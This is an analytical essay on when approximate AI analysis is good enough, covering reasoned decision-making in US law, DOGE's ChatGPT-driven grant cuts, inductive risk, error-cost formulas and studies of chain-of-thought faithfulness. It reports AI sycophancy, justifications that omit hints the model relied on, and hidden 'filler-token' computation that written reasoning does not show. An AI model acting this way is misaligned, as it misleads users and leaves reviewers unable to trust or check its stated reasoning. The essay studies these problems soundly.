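US administrative law turns this into a duty, often called reasoned decision-making. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the Supreme Court's best-known application of this standard, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court ruled against the Department of Transportation because it had not adequately explained why it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. An agency has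 to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Courts also generally judge the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so a better reason that its lawyers think of later won't save it. An agency can therefore lose in court even if its rule was sensible.

In the complaint *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026), humanities organisations accuse an agency of giving no reasoned explanation, relying on factors that Congress did not permit, changing long-standing positions without acknowledging it, and ignoring people who had relied on the old positions. None of these faults is a factual error in the ordinary sense, so a test of accuracy might miss them all.

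In *First Principles*, published in the Harvard Journal on Legislation in April 2026, Ascher argues that a language model can contribute a good deal to work of this kind. A model can survey legal and policy literature, set out competing views, attack a draft, sharpen its prose, and sort public comments so that staff can answer them. These are roughly the jobs of a law clerk or a research assistant.

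Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, and they will usually produce weak but arguable points for whatever conclusion a user hints at. Over a long exchange, the model may start treating a premise the user introduced as established. An official who has already made a decision can therefore get a fluent justification for it without anyone having weighed the arguments for and against it. Ascher suggests asking for the strongest counterarguments before asking for a conclusion, and giving reviewers the prompts along with the output so they can see whether the user steered the model.

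An agency must also respond to every significant public comment on a proposed rule, and there may be thousands. If a model's summary leaves out an important objection, a court may strike down the rule, but staff may have to read all the comments again to check for omissions. Ascher concludes that plans to automate the vast majority of a rulemaking task, including the Transportation Department's, deserve "extreme skepticism". The article deliberately leaves open whether such plans would be lawful.

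A court has since ruled on an extreme example, the government's termination in April 2025 of more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to decide which grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion, without telling it how they defined the term, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. ChatGPT had only brief descriptions from a spreadsheet. Judge Colleen McMahon thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the staff wanted reasons to terminate grants, and had supplied them (quoted in Raw Story's *DOGE's ChatGPT-driven mass grant purge deemed illegal in scathing order*).

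The endowment normally sends a proposal to a panel of peer reviewers, then to staff, then to a council, and finally to the chair, who makes the decision (McMahon, 2026, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*). Chairs have accepted the council's recommendation more than 90% of the time because they trust the peer review. They too rely on conclusions they didn't work out themselves, but people at the earlier stages have evaluated the application and can explain their recommendation.

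McMahon ruled for the grant holders because the terminations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and because DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. The plaintiffs also argued that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious, but McMahon did not list that as a ground for the decision. The ruling is therefore not a finding that reasons written by AI are legally inadequate. McMahon's narrower conclusion about AI was that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" (quoted in Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*), and that choosing it did not excuse what the government did with it.

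One reply to the accountability argument is that human experts also make up their reasons afterwards. Kambhampati and colleagues concede this, citing a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. People explain their decisions to teach or persuade, and the explanation may reveal little about how they decided. For example, a political appointee may choose a policy and then ask the staff to write the justification.

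The other reply is that a reader can judge reasons on their merits, whoever wrote them. Whether a study of braking distances supports a rule doesn't depend on whether a person or Gemini found the study. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) compares a language model to a pen. Describing the pen's movement, however well, won't show whether a legal argument written with it is sound, or "by whom it is owed".

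That last phrase separates an argument's soundness from responsibility for it, which the reply tends to merge. The reply is right that soundness doesn't depend on the author. But somebody also has to stand behind the argument and answer for it, and a pen can't do this. The law reflects the distinction. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the evidence made it reasonable to add a citizenship question to the census. It still rejected the government's explanation because the stated reason, though good enough on its merits, appeared not to be the official's real one.

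An official can still meet this standard with a language model's draft by reading it, checking it, finding it persuasive and defending it in public. An official who adopts a conclusion only because the system is usually right has a reason to trust the system, but no reason about brakes that supports the conclusion. Agencies rely on computer models, such as those of air pollution, but they have to be able to explain and defend the models' assumptions.

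Greater accuracy doesn't weaken this argument. A system that decides claims for disability benefits might give no reasons and be right 999 times in 1,000. Anyone it wrongly refused would have nothing to challenge on appeal, and those it rightly refused couldn't tell that the decision was correct. Some questions, such as how much a railway should have to spend to prevent one expected death, also have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. The argument applies only when someone is owed an explanation. That excludes predicting a protein's shape, and may exclude a company's private estimate of a rival's sales.

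### Epistemia

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, is more concerned about the people who read the output. In his Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually "sounds". The doctor's explanations might be persuasive and even comforting. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues use the word "epistemia" for an observer's inability to tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge any longer.

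Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models can give users "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to compare, whereas a language model returns a single finished answer, so the user can reach a conclusion without weighing any evidence. They argue that this would be a problem even if the answers were accurate. Their paper is theoretical, however, and the experiment most closely associated with the idea supports only a weaker claim.

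*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which six language models labeled 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable. Their labels were compared with those of NewsGuard, a company whose human experts rate news sites against written criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, and two models labeled about a third of those unreliable. The models also made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with others.

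Loru and colleagues then looked for signs of how the models reached their verdicts by giving Google's Gemini only a site's web address. Its score fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is consistent with their suggestion that the models rely on associations from training instead of evaluating what is on the page. But a person who recognises a newspaper's name also draws on its reputation, and the Scientific American article itself includes expectations about the source among the things human readers properly consider.

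The comparison with people fits the theory less well, because the people relied more than the AI agents on how the text sounded. Fifty volunteers with no training in fact-checking each rated six Italian news sites, using the same criteria as a group of Gemini-based agents. On the 27 sites both groups could assess, the volunteers were about as likely to call a site reliable when it was unreliable as when it was reliable. The agents identified all the unreliable sites but struggled with the reliable ones. They also gave weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, whereas the volunteers paid more attention to tone and polished writing. The article in Scientific American contrasts models that follow patterns in language with humans who consult facts and experience, a considerably stronger claim than the findings of Loru and colleagues support. The researchers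 inferred the models' methods from outputs, and they did not test whether reading a model's answer impairs anyone's judgement.

Other researchers have come closer to testing that. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell whether news text was written by a language model or a person. Readers who can't identify the author might still be able to tell whether the text is true. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested the effect on belief directly by showing people political headlines alongside fact checks from a language model. Even a model that identified false headlines accurately did not necessarily make people better at telling true from false. When it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline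 less. This is evidence of harm to readers' judgement, but this harm came from the model's errors and should become rarer as the errors do.

Cabitza and Colombo accept that fluent text can pass for knowledge, but they think Quattrociocchi and colleagues unfairly compare a person who has colleagues, institutions and a lifetime of experience with a model stripped of the people and procedures around it. People on their own also mistake correlation for cause, express too much confidence and rationalise. Their conclusions become dependable largely through written records, replication and hostile review. An organisation can put a language model's output through the same procedures and learn from it, as astronomers learn from telescopes that don't perceive anything.

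Even if readers lose their judgement and stop checking altogether, a more accurate system can leave them better off, at least while its errors are no more serious than before. In the earlier example, 5% of memos contained errors and checking caught half of them, so 2.5% went out wrong. If a better system makes errors in only 1% of memos and readers catch none, 1% go out wrong.

The calculation assumes the 1% is known, but somebody has to measure it. A track record is a count of right and wrong answers, made by people who could tell them apart. The volunteers in the study by Loru and colleagues couldn't have done that counting, and NewsGuard's experts were needed to show how well the models performed. An insurer that checks 300 claims needs employees who can recognise a wrong decision, and it may eventually have none if its staff have only ever read finished answers.

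## The case that it depends on the cost of error

An insurer that uses an AI system to decide claims for cracked phone screens can tolerate some wrong decisions, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in decisions about cancer treatment. People who think that whether approximate performance is good enough depends on the work generalise from cases like these. Philosophers of science had worked out much of this position before language models existed.

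### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethical judgements are part of scientific work itself. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses that evidence can never make certain, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a manufacturer should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

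The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". A little arithmetic shows how the risk affects the standard of evidence. Suppose that releasing a toxic batch is m times as bad as throwing away a safe one, and that the batch is safe with probability s. Releasing it then has an expected loss of (1 − s)m, and throwing it away has an expected loss of s. The manufacturer should release the batch only if

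s > m / (m + 1)

If shipping a toxic batch is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a good one, a manufacturer needs to be more than 99.9% sure a batch is safe before shipping it. If shipping defective buckles is only twice as bad as scrapping good ones, being 67% sure is enough.

Conventional standards can hide this choice. A scientist who tests for an effect at the usual 5% significance level accepts a false alarm in one of every 20 tests where there is no effect, however much harm a false alarm would do. Rudner wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves how sure they should be.

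### Reporting a probability instead

The main objection is that analysts needn't accept or reject anything. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argues that they should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. This division of labour is attractive because one result often serves several decisions. A farmer may use an estimate of flood risk to decide where to park a tractor, and a company may use it to decide where to build a chemical plant. No single standard of evidence suits both decisions, but the analyst can report the same probability for both.

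Rudner anticipated the objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. But a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain may just be expressing a degree of confidence, without accepting a further hypothesis about it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, if a ministry's template allows only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, an adviser whose estimate falls near a boundary has to choose which way to err.

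Douglas gives a stronger reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that analysts make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists re-examined the female rats' liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each time they counted a different number of tumours on the same slides. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

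If a pathologist wrongly calls every borderline growth harmless, dioxin looks safer than it is and the public may be harmed. Calling them all cancerous can make dioxin look too dangerous, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally reduce bias, but here the higher doses had also caused other visible liver damage, which could suggest which rats had received them.

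Interpreting the counts also required judgement. With only 50 female rats at each dose, the study was too small to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in 100, so seeing no effect at the lowest dose didn't show that the dose was safe. Countries that nevertheless assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed no safe threshold, such as the United States.

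A regulator who receives only the final probability can't correct for choices like these. An analyst can partly preserve Jeffrey's division of labour by reporting how the result changes with each choice, but a long analysis contains too many choices to do this for all of them. Douglas also limits the role of values. The consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence a person should demand, but wanting a hypothesis to be true is never evidence for it.

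The same problem arises when a language model values a company, because it decides many borderline questions, such as which competitors are comparable and whether to leave out an unusual year of sales. Unless the client specifies the cut-offs for these decisions, nobody has set them with the client's possible losses in mind. Asking the model for a probability helps only if its stated confidence is a good guide to how often it is right.

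### Fit for a stated use

Adequacy for purpose applies similar thinking to analysts' tools. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) develops an idea that Parker had applied to climate models in 2009. Most scientific models contain simplifications that their makers know to be false, so asking whether a model is true is usually pointless. Asking whether observations have "confirmed" it can be harmful, because people may then trust it on questions where the simplifications matter. Parker argues that evaluators should instead ask whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

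A model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes the users, their procedure and their circumstances. For example, a model might be adequate for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center to predict whether the sea will rise above a hazardous level at certain places within 48 hours, but inadequate for someone who starts it with poorer data. Parker allows the required likelihood of success to vary with the importance of the purpose, which brings in Rudner's point about the consequences of mistakes. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, connect the two ideas explicitly and argue that an assessment of scientific work can account for social and ethical values by including them among the goals the work has to serve.

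By this standard, a vendor that advertises a legal AI system as 95% accurate has not shown that it is adequate for anything. An experienced solicitor may notice that an answer relies on a repealed statute, but a tenant with no legal training would not. The same system could therefore be adequate for the solicitor and inadequate for the tenant.

Features other than accuracy, such as speed, also matter. Parker discusses a study by Haasnoot and colleagues in which researchers needed a model to compare water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of this century. The model had to run fast enough to test many policies during a five-year programme, so a more detailed but slower model could have been worse for the purpose. Supporters of approximate AI analysis can make the same argument when a decision has a deadline.

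The Rhine researchers couldn't test their model's long-range predictions directly, so they checked whether part of it put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. The more such tests differ from the model's real use, the weaker the evidence they provide. For example, a model of how radioactive material spreads might do well over simple terrain but still be wrong about a reactor surrounded by hills.

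One objection is that this standard is too demanding, since evaluators often can't tell whether a model is adequate for the purpose they care about. Parker suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still useful. Climate scientists who can't show that a model predicts regional rainfall within a stated margin may be able to show that it reveals what could happen. Similarly, a company that doesn't trust an AI system to value an acquisition may have good evidence that the system can list risks for a human valuer to investigate.

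Deciding who should do the evaluating is harder. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test when the people who generate data are separate from those who use it. Language models raise a similar problem because developers can't foresee every use, and buyers, who know their own purpose, may know little about the model.

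### Where the threshold lies

The expected loss from errors can be turned into a rule for choosing between human and AI analysis. Suppose that a human analysis costs H and contains an error with probability q. An AI analysis costs A and contains an error with probability p, which is greater than q. As before, L is the average cost of an undetected error. If nobody checks the work, the total expected cost is H + qL for the human analysis and A + pL for the AI analysis. The AI analysis is cheaper overall when A + pL < H + qL, which rearranges to

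L < (H − A) / (p − q)

The fraction is the money saved on each analysis divided by the accompanying increase in the error rate.

In a hypothetical case, a human analysis costs $5,000 and is wrong 4% of the time, while an AI analysis costs $50 and is wrong 10% of the time. The AI saves $4,950 per analysis but adds 6 percentage points to the error rate, so the two options break even when an error costs $82,500 ($4,950 / 0.06). If an error costs less than that, unchecked AI analysis is the better choice even though it is wrong two and a half times as often.

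If a human review costs $1,000 and catches a share c of the errors, and correcting them is free, reviewed AI analysis costs A + $1,000 + p(1 − c)L. If the review catches 70% of errors, 3% of the AI analyses are still wrong, compared with 4% of the unreviewed human ones. AI with review is also cheaper, so it is the better choice at any L. If the review catches only 30%, 7% are still wrong, and AI with review is the better choice only when L is below about $131,700. With these figures, the review has to catch at least 60% of errors for AI with review to be the better choice at every L.

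That comparison includes a review of the AI system's work but not of the human analyst's. If the same $1,000 review also catches 70% of the human analyst's errors, 1.2% of the human analyses still contain errors when delivered, and reviewed human work becomes the better choice once L passes $275,000. The table shows the total expected cost of each option.

| Option | L = $20,000 | L = $100,000 | L = $500,000 |
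|---|---|---|---|
| Human, no review | $5,800 | $9,000 | $25,000 |
| AI, no review | $2,050 | $10,050 | $50,050 |
| AI, review catches 30% | $2,450 | $8,050 | $36,050 |
| AI, review catches 70% | $1,650 | $4,050 | $16,050 |
| Human, review catches 70% | $6,240 | $7,200 | $12,000 |

The threshold is very sensitive to the gap between the error rates. If a company estimated the AI error rate by checking 300 analyses and finding 30 errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 14%. Even if the company knew the human rate exactly, the threshold for unchecked work could then be anywhere from about $50,000 to $165,000. The threshold also rises as AI systems improve. If p falls to q or below, there is no threshold, and the cheaper AI analysis is the better choice at every L.

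### What the formula leaves out

An average can hide rare, very large losses. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $4.9 million. The average is about $50,000, below the threshold of $82,500. But if 10% of analyses contain an error, one analysis in 1,000 causes the $4.9 million loss, and a firm that does 200 a year has about an 18% chance of at least one such loss each year. A firm with $2 million in reserves should not take that chance. A short trial probably wouldn't reveal the risk either.

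*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for AI agents. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average, so the paper treats safety as a separate, hard constraint.

The formula also treats each analysis in isolation, but many organisations may use the same model. If 100 firms each have a human analyst who is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, about ten firms will be wrong on a given question, and very rarely more than 20. If all 100 firms instead get the same answer from one AI system with the same error rate, there is a 10% chance that they are all wrong at once. The expected number of errors is ten in both cases, but the total losses may be greater when the errors coincide. One bank that overvalues a kind of loan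 can sell its holdings to others, but if every bank has made the same mistake, there may be no buyers when they discover it. Competitors who reach different conclusions also have a reason to check their work.

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, predicts this kind of herding in business strategy. In 2006 most of the phone industry believed that a good phone needed physical keys and a removable battery. McBride argues that a language model of the time would have repeated this advice to every company, and none would have got the idea for the iPhone from it. This thought experiment doesn't measure how often models share errors, and the phone companies already agreed with each other without AI. One advantage of a shared error is that the developer may be able to fix it for everyone once someone finds it.

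Finally, the person who chooses the method may not bear the loss. A firm that saves $4,950 per analysis but pays only a tenth of the cost of its errors will find unchecked AI cheaper until L reaches $825,000, ten times the threshold when everyone's losses are counted. An insurer may even save money when its system wrongly refuses a claim, unless the customer appeals. If the Department of Transportation drafts rules faster, it saves staff time, while passengers and people who live near railways bear most of the risk.

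Counting everyone's losses in L would correct the arithmetic, but it wouldn't settle whether the department may impose a risk on passengers to save money. Steele appeals to the difference between private and public decisions in arguing that science advisers must make value judgements, and that difference matters here too. A person whose benefits claim goes to a chatbot usually hasn't accepted the risk, unlike someone who uses one to check their own lease. Such a claimant is also owed reasons, which the formula doesn't account for.

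### Autonomy and difficulty

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University turn the third view into a rule that people should require more reliability from an agent as its autonomy increases. A bad suggestion from an AI coding assistant is mostly an annoyance if a programmer reviews the code before using it, but the mistakes of an AI customer-service agent that issues refunds by itself take effect immediately. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

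The researchers argue for this rule but did not test it, although they measured how reliable agents are in the same paper. Established industries already match reliability to consequences in a similar way. US aviation regulators, for instance, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

In the formula, autonomy mainly affects c, the share of errors that somebody catches, and is little guide to L. A fully autonomous system that recommends songs can be wrong constantly without doing much harm, while an analyst's draft of a pipeline rule could be dangerous even if three people sign it. Autonomy is thus a useful warning sign but a poor substitute for the cost of error. The rule also works only if human reviewers catch enough errors.

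In the 90% example, it matters that the errors are unpredictable. Suppose all of an agent's errors occur in one recognisable fifth of its cases, such as contracts governed by foreign law. With the invented figures used earlier, a company could send those cases to human analysts and leave the rest to the agent. The average cost would fall to $1,040 per case, and only 0.8% of all cases would contain errors, assuming the analysts still erred 4% of the time on the harder cases. The company could not divide the work this way if the agent had the same overall accuracy but its errors could occur in any case.

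McBride ranks business strategy tasks by how difficult they are for language models, and therefore by how much managers can rely on the results.

| Difficulty for models | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Easiest | Finding text, combining information from several sources, applying standard strategy frameworks |
| Slightly harder | Drawing analogies, suggesting simple strategies, generalising from examples, routine calculations |
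| Difficult | Explaining puzzling observations, deduction, working out causes and effects, inventing new strategies |
| Most difficult | Deciding under deep uncertainty, long-range planning, ideas that contradict several accepted beliefs |

The ranking rests on the claim that models do best with whatever was common in their training text. *Mean Articulation Machines* cites experiments from 2023 in which models could decode messages where each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, a cipher often used online, but failed when the shift was two places, though the rule is just as simple. In the same experiments, models recalled the birthdays of very famous people 99% of the time and those of obscure people about 23% of the time. If current models still show some of this pattern, p depends on the subject as well as the task, and a manager should expect more errors about a small private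 competitor than about Apple.

The ranking's claim about the most difficult work now looks doubtful. McBride writes that language models in their current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". The paper appeared in March 2026, and two months later OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem. That result is a strong reason to doubt that the architecture rules out breakthroughs, although success in mathematics doesn't show that models can devise the next iPhone. Managers should base their estimates of p on recent tests.

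The difficulty of a task is also different from the harm an error in it can do. Applying a standard framework is among the easiest tasks in the ranking, yet a board might approve a billion-dollar takeover because of the result. Inventing a new strategy is among the hardest, but if a model suggests 50 and 49 are useless, the manager has lost perhaps half an hour reading them.

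## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A reviewer looking for errors in an AI system's analysis will naturally start with the reasoning the model wrote. Several experiments since 2024 cast doubt on the value of that text. They bear on three separate claims, though people often cite them together as evidence that AI reasoning is an illusion. The first claim is that the text is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe the computation that led to the answer. The second is that the model's method is narrow and works only on problems like those in its training data. The third is that the model's answers are unreliable.

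None of these claims implies the others. A model could solve every problem by a general method while its written reasoning is nonsense, or it could accurately describe a shortcut it used that will fail on the next case.

### Dots instead of words

The clearest evidence that a model can compute something without writing it down comes from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). They trained a tiny language model from scratch, with 34 million adjustable numbers compared with DeepSeek V3's 671 billion. They trained it to report whether a list contained three numbers whose digits, added position by position, give totals that end in zero. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 does, because the last three numbers give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The model got 100% right with a row of dots between the question and the answer, but did poorly on long lists when it had to answer at once,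 even after five times as much training.

Dots can help because the network performs a fixed amount of calculation at every token, including a meaningless one. At each dot it can add one pair of numbers, and a later layer can then look for a third number that cancels the sum. This works only if the problem splits into parts that the network can handle at the same time. Written steps are more powerful in theory, because the model can feed one result into the next calculation. The tiny model needed training examples designed for the purpose, and it didn't learn to use dots from more natural chains of thought. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from the dots.

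*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) has since found that two large open models benefit from dots without special training. On systems of equations, dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%, though the gains on some other tasks were only a few points. When the researchers copied the network's stored values at the dots from one problem into another, the second problem's answer changed about 35% of the time, so the hidden calculation was affecting the result.

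When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in words instead, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it. We would expect this timing if the model used the written steps to reach its answer, although the timing alone doesn't prove that it did. The experiments with dots show that a model can calculate without writing anything meaningful, but they don't show that ordinary chains of thought play no part in producing the answer.

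### Wrong steps and idle steps

In 2025, Kambhampati's laboratory tested whether the reasoning steps have to be correct. According to Quanta Magazine, replacing all of a model's correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct chains sometimes wrote invalid ones, even when its answer was right. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Kambhampati compares such text to the noises someone might make on the phone to convince a fitness trainer they are doing crunches.

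This is good evidence that the written reasoning can be unfaithful, but it gives no reason to distrust the answers, which were as good as before. It also doesn't show that commercial models produce their answers independently of their written steps. A model trained on nonsense steps has to learn to answer without meaningful ones, whereas a model trained on sound steps may come to rely on them.

Weiyan Shi and colleagues at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much the written steps in large open reasoning models affect their answers. Quanta Magazine reports that between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to benchmark maths questions, and removing half of them barely reduced accuracy. The other 40% to 70% did have some effect. A step that doesn't change the answer may still be a genuine check, as when an accountant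 adds up a column a second time and gets the same total. But the steps that affect the answer look just like those that don't, which makes the reasoning hard to review.

Omissions are probably a bigger problem for analytic work. In tests by Chen and colleagues, cited by Brauer and colleagues, reasoning models often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. In some settings they mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in others. A model valuing a company might likewise see the client's hoped-for price in a covering email, settle on a figure close to it, and write a justification that never mentions the email.

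Written reasoning may be more trustworthy on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues argue that a model can't easily hide what it is doing from a reader when it has to write out its reasoning to solve the task. This fits the theory behind the dots, since a long calculation in which each result depends on the last is hard to do without writing it down.

How a model found a mathematical proof doesn't matter much, because a reader can check every line. But if someone reads in a valuation memo that the analyst looked at eight comparable companies and rejected three as too small, they have to trust that size was the reason.

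### The Apple puzzles

The best-known attack on AI reasoning, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), mainly concerns the answers. This Apple study tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Checker Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places, takes (n + 1)² − 1. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks. The models had no tools, and software checked every move.

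The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. Ordinary language models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but worse on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed an 11-move River Crossing. Sceptics welcomed the results, and *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took them as further evidence that reasoning models can't reason reliably about problems unlike their training data.

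Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Its most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short to save space. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, nearly all the attempts succeeded, though there were too few for a firm conclusion.

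Apple's researchers dropped the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and defended the rest. Models had begun to fail River Crossing at three pairs, which is solvable. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. Lawsen's explanation that models stop early to save space can't account for these failures, because a model that does so doesn't make an illegal move first.

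An independent replication supports each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length was no longer an issue, and the model still had trouble at around eight disks. But it reliably solved a River Crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

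It is harder to tell whether the failures show a narrow method. A model that followed the right procedure but got one move in 1,000 wrong, and never corrected itself, would solve about 77% of 8-disk puzzles, 36% of 10-disk puzzles and less than 2% of 12-disk puzzles. The collapse would look sudden even though the model used the same sound procedure throughout. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's data. Errors frequent enough to cause a first mistake at around move 40 would also ruin many 31-move solutions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet got almost entirely right.

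Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, think that models know what to do but make mistakes in doing it. To test execution without planning, they gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named some of the words, and asked for a running total. They measured how many steps a model could complete with at least a 50% chance of making no mistake. DeepSeek V3 could not complete four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Writing out the reasoning can therefore make a large difference to the answer, whether or not the text accurately describes the process.

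Small improvements in accuracy per step have large effects on this measure. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it has an even chance of completing H steps, where

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises H from about 69 steps to about 693.

A faulty cash-flow forecast is just as bad for a company whether the error was a slip or a misunderstanding. But slips are easier to prevent, since an agent can write a program to do the calculation. Apple's researchers banned tools, which made sense for a test of reasoning, but a buyer should care about how the system performs with its tools.

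Bubeck's claim that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue" would be easy to test, but nobody appears to have published a rerun on GPT-5.5 or anything later. The closest is *LEAD*, in which Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, with repeated votes on each move. It solved every puzzle with 14 pieces a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16. It handled most moves reliably but got a few wrong more than half the time, and voting can't correct an error that most of the votes share. On the hardest moves they inspected, the model had usually added an extra piece to a long row of identical ones. When they also had it work out eight moves ahead, it solved every puzzle with 15 pieces a side and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The models Apple tested had collapsed on this puzzle at 24 moves.

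Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, also found that newer models performed better. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of tests across nine kinds of puzzle and Gemini 3 Pro passed more than 70%, though every model failed some of the hardest levels. The paper treats a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, but occasional slips would also produce such a drop. Together, these studies make it plausible that the particular limits Apple found are out of date, but they don't show that newer models have no such limits.

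### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati hypothesizes that models rely on approximate retrieval, stitching together steps from worked examples in their training. This would also explain how the chain of thought helps, since writing it out would make the model more likely to produce something close to a worked solution it has absorbed. Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory, where related words may help but hardly need to make sense.

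If the hypothesis is right, wrong or meaningless text should sometimes work as well as correct text, as it did in his laboratory's experiment. Models should also improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so produce many examples of success. And a model's accuracy should depend more on how familiar a type of problem is than on how hard it is to compute.

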